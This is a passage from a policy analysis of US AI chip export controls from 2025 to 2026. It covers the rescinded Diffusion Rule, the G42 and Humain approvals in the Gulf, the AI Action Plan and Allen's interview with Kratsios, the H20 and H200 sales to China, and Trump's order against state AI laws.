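Four months later, on May 13, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive," according to BABL AI's *Commerce Department Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule, Tightens Global Chip Export Controls*. He promised a replacement rule. Nvidia, which had opposed the Diffusion Rule from the start, welcomed the decision.

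Trump was touring the Gulf that week. On May 15 he and the Emirati president unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42, with a first phase of 1 gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A preliminary agreement covered 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year from 2025, according to AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states. G42 would reportedly get a fifth of them and American companies the rest. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia announced a first sale of 18,000 GB300s to Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

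If G42's 100,000 chips a year were B200s, they would equal about 227,000 H100s by Harithas's ratios, more than four times what the rule allowed the whole country through 2027. The limit for an approved company is a fairer comparison, and G42's first-year chips would have been more than double that limit too. The country quota would not have applied to the other 400,000 chips, which would have come under the 7 percent limit on American companies.

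Power could also have been a constraint. The UAE study cites a forecast that the country would have about 5.4 gigawatts of spare generating capacity in 2030, and a full 5-gigawatt campus would use more than 90 percent of it.

In the same set of interviews as Egan, Adamson said she had seen robust security at the data center she visited and noted that American companies would operate about 80 percent of the computing capacity going to the UAE. Her main worry was that the United States could not easily get the chips back once it had shipped them, so it had to be sure of the controls beforehand, and the Commerce Department needed the capacity to check on them. She also warned that the Gulf states had a record of surveillance and human rights abuses, and that a current ally might later become a competitor.

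David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought security agreements could easily deal with the diversion of chips to China, on the principle of "trust but verify." Adamson replied that nobody had yet explained what the verifying would involve. Sacks's argument is stronger for smuggling than for remote use, because an inspector can count the servers in a building but can't tell from the count who is using them from abroad. Other officials said the deals would keep the Gulf on American technology and that China would lose out. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported this argument with some skepticism.

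A group of Senate Democrats called the agreements a "breathtaking rollback" of export controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, also asked for verifiable safeguards. Other critics, cited in the legal journal Just Security, thought the Gulf projects would take data centers away from the United States. The UAE study gives that view some support. Nearly all the big cloud companies consulted for it said they would find the UAE at least as attractive as the United States if licenses kept coming quickly. But they said so partly because they were short of power at home, so some of the Gulf capacity would probably add to US capacity rather than replace it.

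### What Washington approved

The first large approvals for the two Gulf companies took six months. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements." The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not specify these requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo that supports the sales, calls for the department to publish them.

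The table compares the approvals with the limits in the abandoned rule. The figures for the deals are calculations from Harithas's ratios.

| Limit or deal | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: one middle-tier country through 2027 | 49,901 |
| Diffusion Rule: one approved company, end of 2025 | 100,000 |
| Diffusion Rule: one approved company, end of 2026 | 270,000 |
| Humain's first order, May 2025 (18,000 GB300s) | 68,000 |
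| G42's reported share for one year (100,000 chips, if B200s) | 227,000 |
| Approval of November 2025, each company (35,000 GB300s) | 133,000 |

The approval gave G42 more than the rule would have allowed it in 2025, but only about half of what it could have had by the end of 2026. In May, Trump's policy looked far more generous than Biden's, but by November the difference for G42 was much smaller, assuming it would have qualified under Biden's rule.

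### What replaced the rule

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the federal regulations for another 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to look into this. On May 12, 2026, the GAO decided that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that they should weigh the risk of ignoring it.

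The replacement took effect on November 19, 2026. Oddly, BIS's announcement says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, and has no worldwide tier system. It restores the earlier license requirements for a list of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, though buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Harithas had named the first four of these among the countries the Diffusion Rule would hurt.

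The new rule also covers the remote access that worried Egan. Exporters now need a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent, in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, which works out to about 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to get a license. ByteDance's planned capacity in Malaysia would far exceed this threshold.

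The new rule is more direct than the Diffusion Rule because it restricts chips based on who uses them. The Diffusion Rule's national quotas would have restricted an Indian hospital as well as a Chinese shell company. But the new rule relies on data centers knowing who their customers are, which shell companies are set up to hide.

### Progress in the Gulf

The campus in Abu Dhabi is behind the pace of the original announcements. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt project whose partners include OpenAI and Oracle. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. The Middle East Institute's memo assumes 500,000 chips per gigawatt, while Humain's latest order implies about 320,000 per gigawatt, so 200 megawatts would hold between 64,000 and 100,000 chips. The preliminary agreement implied a million chips for the country by the end of 2026. Microsoft's data centers hold additional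 chips, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

The UAE study had discussed hackers, insiders and break-ins, but missiles proved the more immediate danger. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now expect to spread the rest of the 5 gigawatts over several sites and are considering air defenses and underground halls, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 said work was going as planned.

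Humain is serving customers with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, as Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September. In October, Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, or about 27,000 chips, including 50 megawatts for an American customer it did not name. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned start. Companies tend to announce megawatts and plans, so it is hard to establish how many chips have arrived.

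### Open models and the "Third Way"

The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, so developers in the middle tier do have the alternative that Harithas described.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so Chinese labs reached that position without American chip quotas pushing customers toward them. For the same reason, no one can tell how many more users they would have gained under the rule.

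There is little sign of his "Third Way" in the Gulf. The UAE has its own models, Jais and Falcon, but Emirati professionals told CSIS in 2024 that these performed poorly and that they used American models at work. G42 and Humain have both avoided depending on Nvidia alone, but the alternatives they have announced so far, such as AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, are also American.

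## The AI Action Plan and chip sales to China

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that promised stronger export controls. The week before, Nvidia had announced that the administration would let it sell H20 chips to China again. Allen asked one of the plan's main authors about the apparent contradiction a week after the plan's release, and he was still arguing for controls when he testified to the Senate in December.

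### What the plan proposes

David Sacks and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) developed the plan, which has over 90 actions for federal agencies, according to Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025). The actions fall under three pillars in the plan's text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces.

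The innovation pillar is mainly about removing obstacles. Agencies would look for regulations to repeal, and would consider a state's AI laws before giving that state AI-related money. The government would buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias." The pillar also supports open-weight models, retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and research into why models behave as they do.

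The infrastructure pillar calls for exempting many data centers from detailed environmental review, opening federal land to them, keeping existing power plants from closing early, and training more electricians.

The international pillar combines selling American AI abroad with keeping it from China. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages of chips, models and software, and federal finance agencies would help foreign buyers pay for them. The plan suggests using location features in the chips to check that they have not gone to China. It also proposes working with intelligence agencies to trace smuggled chips, extending export controls on chipmaking machines to their sub-systems, and pressing allies to match American rules, with tariffs if they refuse.

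Trump signed three executive orders the same day, on faster permits for data centers, the export packages, and ideological bias in the AI the government buys. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, noted that the plan's key ideas were otherwise only proposals, limited to what federal agencies could do. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between the plan's language of American "dominance" and its goal of getting allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worried about depending on US cloud companies. Harithas had made a similar criticism of the Diffusion Rule.

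The plan also did not cover the H20 chip. In *Experts React*, a CSIS collection of short responses, Girishankar (2025) noted that the administration had changed its chip controls without fully reassessing the security risks, and that the plan did not address this.

### Allen's interview with Michael Kratsios

Allen interviewed Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, at CSIS on July 30. The interview, transcribed in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), was friendly. The two had worked together in Trump's first term, and Allen began by ranking Kratsios in the top quarter of political appointees. He also praised the plan for listing real actions and accepting tradeoffs, unlike most government strategies, which he described as lists of "nice things that they wish would happen." But several of his questions were about the plan's weak points.

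He asked why American companies needed help with exports when foreign customers already wanted to buy. Kratsios answered that in the first Trump administration he had tried to persuade foreign ministers to replace Huawei telecom equipment. Many refused, even though he thought the Western alternatives were better, because the United States could not offer attractive packages. A technology minister does not want to choose a cloud company, an AI model and applications separately. Kratsios thought the stakes were higher with AI, because governments would feed their citizens' tax and health records into the models. He wanted the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which were more accustomed to financing things like aircraft and ports, to learn to finance AI.

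Price and financing may be harder problems than packaging. Erin Murphy, another contributor to *Experts React*, wrote that Huawei had won customers with low prices. She also noted that the law directs the DFC toward low- and lower-middle-income countries, where few projects can attract private finance.

Allen then asked how relaxing the H20 rules was consistent with promises of tougher controls. Kratsios answered that the best chips would stay off limits and that every H20 sale would need a license. When Allen suggested that the usual bans on military and intelligence buyers would apply, Kratsios said only that officials would consider them, and Allen did not follow up.

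They agreed more on enforcement. Allen said he had been "howling into the void" for years about involving the intelligence agencies, which helped enforce export controls during the Cold War but stopped in the 1990s. He also welcomed the idea of controlling components of chipmaking machines. Kratsios explained that many of these components are American, and that Washington can use an American part to claim authority over a whole foreign machine.

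Like Sacks, Kratsios was less worried about smuggling, because AI chips sit in racks that weigh tons and inspectors could count them. To stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, he wanted data centers to check who their customers were and watch for very large training runs, which he thought were "pretty easy to flag." But Washington did not require these checks until November 2026, more than 15 months later. By then every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). An export lawyer quoted in the article thought some of that training might have happened in data centers outside China.

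Kratsios also rejected the idea that chips were scarce, and said the big American cloud companies had all they needed. This contradicted Allen's argument in March that any chip sold to China would come at the expense of a customer elsewhere. Later evidence supports Allen. In November 2026, Nvidia said new restrictions would not hurt its overall revenue because it had a backlog of orders for newer chips.

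The interview also clarified the future of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Allen said he had heard people in Washington call it everything from the world's most important agency to one that should close immediately. Under the plan, CAISI tests American models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Chinese models for censorship and hidden flaws. Kratsios wanted it to focus on the science of measurement. He said the best test for biological risk was still to have a biologist question the model, a method that would be hard to turn into an international standard.

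### Doubts from other CSIS programs

*Experts React* drew most of its contributors from outside the Wadhwani center. Girishankar, who heads CSIS's Economic Security and Technology Department, praised the plan's ambition but doubted that the government could carry it out, because tariffs were disrupting the supply of chips, the construction boom would need more workers than the country had, and responsibility for exports was spread over many agencies. He also wanted a much larger fund to finance AI exports.

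Leslie Abrahams, of the energy program, objected that households may end up subsidizing some of the world's richest companies, because a utility that builds power lines and plants for a data center can spread the cost over all its customers. She thought the permitting order made this worse by offering those companies discounted land and directing public loans toward AI projects. She proposed making data center developers pay for the capacity they need.

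In his contribution, Matthew Borman mostly raised questions. He asked whether Commerce would keep processing ordinary chip licenses while it evaluated the export packages, whether an approved package would still need a license, and whether location checks could work without slowing the chips or making them less secure. He also asked whether Commerce had the resources for closer monitoring, and Kessler's 2026 budget request suggests that it did not.

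James Lewis, a senior adviser at CSIS, disagreed with Allen most directly. "Technology denial and export controls won't preserve the U.S. lead," he wrote, because other countries would develop AI with or without American help. He wanted American companies to capture the global market before Chinese ones did. Allen accepted that controls could only delay China, but he thought the delay was very valuable because computing power was almost certainly the largest American advantage. Lewis's comment is a few paragraphs long and offers no evidence on this point. Lewis also supported "reasonable restraints on chip manufacturing," and Allen considers controls on chipmaking equipment the most important, so the two may disagree less about equipment than about finished chips.

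### From the H20 to the H200

The US government reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip twice in 2025. In April, the center's podcast episode *Tariffs, Nvidia’s H20 Export Control Exemption, and OMB’s New AI Guidance* discussed reports that the chip would be exempt from new export controls. The administration restricted it that month. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10, and within days Nvidia said it would get licenses to resume sales. In August, the government agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue, a deal that Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) described as an export fee in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim*.

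Allen was blunter about the H20 on the podcast than he had been with Kratsios. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025) quotes him saying it was "crystal clear" that the best Chinese AI companies thought H20s would help them. He noted that the plan compared AI to the space race, and that selling computers to the Soviet space program had been illegal. He also said he wasn't sure the administration's decisions were all "rowing in the same direction."

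The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025) offered the explanation that officials had begun to treat export controls as something to trade away in negotiations with Beijing. Trump later gave this explanation some support. In November 2026, his Treasury secretary said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

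In December 2025, Trump went much further and agreed to sales of the H200, which combines the banned H100's processor with more and faster memory. Nvidia would route the chips through the United States, where the government would collect a 25 percent tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the administration switched from a fee on sales to a tariff on imports.

China was reluctant to buy Nvidia's chips. The center had already discussed a reported Chinese ban on them in *Is China Done with Nvidia’s AI Chips?*. Early in 2026, CSIS's *The Future of Nvidia’s H200 in China and the Pentagon's New AI* covered the formal American policy on the H200 and Beijing's decision to block imports. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to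 China*. But in July 2026 he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

Beijing relented a little in August and let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200 chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that American licenses were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

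Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At Allen's price range of $25,000 to $60,000 for a leading chip, that would be 40,000 to 96,000 H200s. Their total processing power would be 5 to 11 percent of that of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

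Chinese demand outside China may be worth much more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on foreign data centers could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, Technopolis News reported. Even the lower figure is more than four times the annual rate of Nvidia's third-quarter sales to China. The sales of H20s and H200s at the center of the public argument were therefore probably the smaller route to American computing power.

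### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia argues that sales to China pay for research, and that export controls encourage foreign customers to design products without American technology. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country." The Trump administration hoped to keep China "hooked on" American technology, as the research firm Rhodium Group put it.

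The best reason to take this argument seriously is software. Chinese programmers with Nvidia chips write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. If they have to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead, they help Huawei find and fix problems in CANN, its alternative to CUDA. Selling China chips much weaker than the best American ones might therefore slow Huawei down with little downside, especially if Chinese companies could rent or smuggle better chips anyway. The argument is much stronger for the H20 than for the H200, which is good enough to train leading models.

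Allen responded to the general case for selling chips to China in his Senate testimony of December 2, days before the H200 decision. He thought Nvidia's arguments assumed that China's strategy depended mainly on US actions. In his view, China wanted self-sufficiency whatever the US did, and there was no simple link between export controls and Chinese progress.

Allen took two of his examples from industries without export controls. The United States never restricted the equipment for making silicon solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. In electric cars, Tesla helped its own competitors develop. It moved into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018, and its Shanghai factory came to buy more than 95 percent of its parts from local suppliers. Those suppliers now also serve Tesla's rivals, and most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly work for those rivals.

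These examples show that open trade does not keep China dependent but, as Allen acknowledged, not that controls would have stopped it. He also cited a 2024 Bernstein Research analysis, which he read as showing that technical and market complexity predicted China's progress in chips better than controls did. This partly undercuts his case, because it means China would have struggled to build advanced chipmaking machines even without controls. But controls can also stop China from buying the machines, as the ban on EUV sales did.

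Allen conceded that American pressure had increased China's determination. After Washington acted against the telecom company ZTE in 2018, the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to replace American technology. YMTC faced no significant controls at the time, so it was preparing for future ones. But Allen argued that wanting to replace foreign suppliers did not mean China could do so.

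Allen then asked what would happen if the United States offered to sell China unlimited nuclear submarines. By Nvidia's logic, American submarine makers would gain revenue, Chinese ones would lose customers, and the American lead would grow. In reality, Allen said, China would buy the submarines, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards.

Allen used the submarine comparison to defend controls on chipmaking equipment. It works fairly well there, because a company can take a machine apart and learn how to build one. It is weaker for finished AI chips. Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing, and it can't learn how to make an Nvidia chip without EUV just by owning one. Submarines also have no equivalent of CUDA to keep customers from switching. Finally, governments fund submarine research, whereas Nvidia funds its own from sales.

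Beijing's response to the H200 is better evidence for Allen's argument than the submarines are. Washington offered China a much better chip than Huawei's, and China refused most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, thinks Beijing preferred to build demand for its own chip industry. That is hard to reconcile with the hope of keeping China dependent on American chips. But the refusals limited the harm that Allen and other critics had feared from the sales.

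### The order against state AI laws

The plan also proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. Kratsios told Allen in July that the executive branch's tools for this were "pretty niche" and that the real solution required Congress. But Congress had already voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to put a similar provision in the annual defense bill failed later in the year.

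On December 11, Trump instead signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Mehta, by then the Wadhwani center's director, responded the next day in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*.

Mehta wanted a single national standard to eventually replace state laws. He accepted that conflicting rules burden companies, especially small ones, and that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted over 100. But he objected to attacking those laws before Congress had written a replacement. He saw little evidence that they were slowing AI, and thought removing them would make a skeptical public less willing to use it. In a Gallup poll he cited, 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data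 security even if development slowed. He also thought the United States could hardly ask other countries to agree on common rules when it had none of its own.

The poll shows that Americans want rules, but not that they want different rules in each state. The lack of evidence for a slowdown is also weak support, since many of the laws were new. But Mehta's main point holds, because Congress had worked on a national privacy law for more than 20 years without passing one, which left little reason to rely on a promise of future federal AI rules.

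He expected the order to run into legal trouble. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explained that a president cannot override state laws by executive order and that Congress had not given him that power. The law firm Goodwin (2025) also doubted that the order could succeed where the moratorium had failed, and noted that many state AI rules were about to take effect. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, and New York enacted a similar one within weeks of the order.

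### What the administration had carried out by late 2026

Apart from the three executive orders, the government moved quickly on some of the plan's actions. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered their security flaws and how they repeated Chinese Communist Party positions. The next month, Commerce began setting up the program for export packages.

Progress on export controls was slower. Commerce did not require the customer checks that Kratsios had described until its November 2026 rule. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters now have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, even indirectly. Commerce issued the rule without the usual period for public comment.

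Two other proposals were still before Congress that month. ABC News reported that senators had bills to make the Commerce Department track AI chips and to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. Another Senate proposal would let Congress review licenses for advanced chip sales to China, a step the plan had not suggested.
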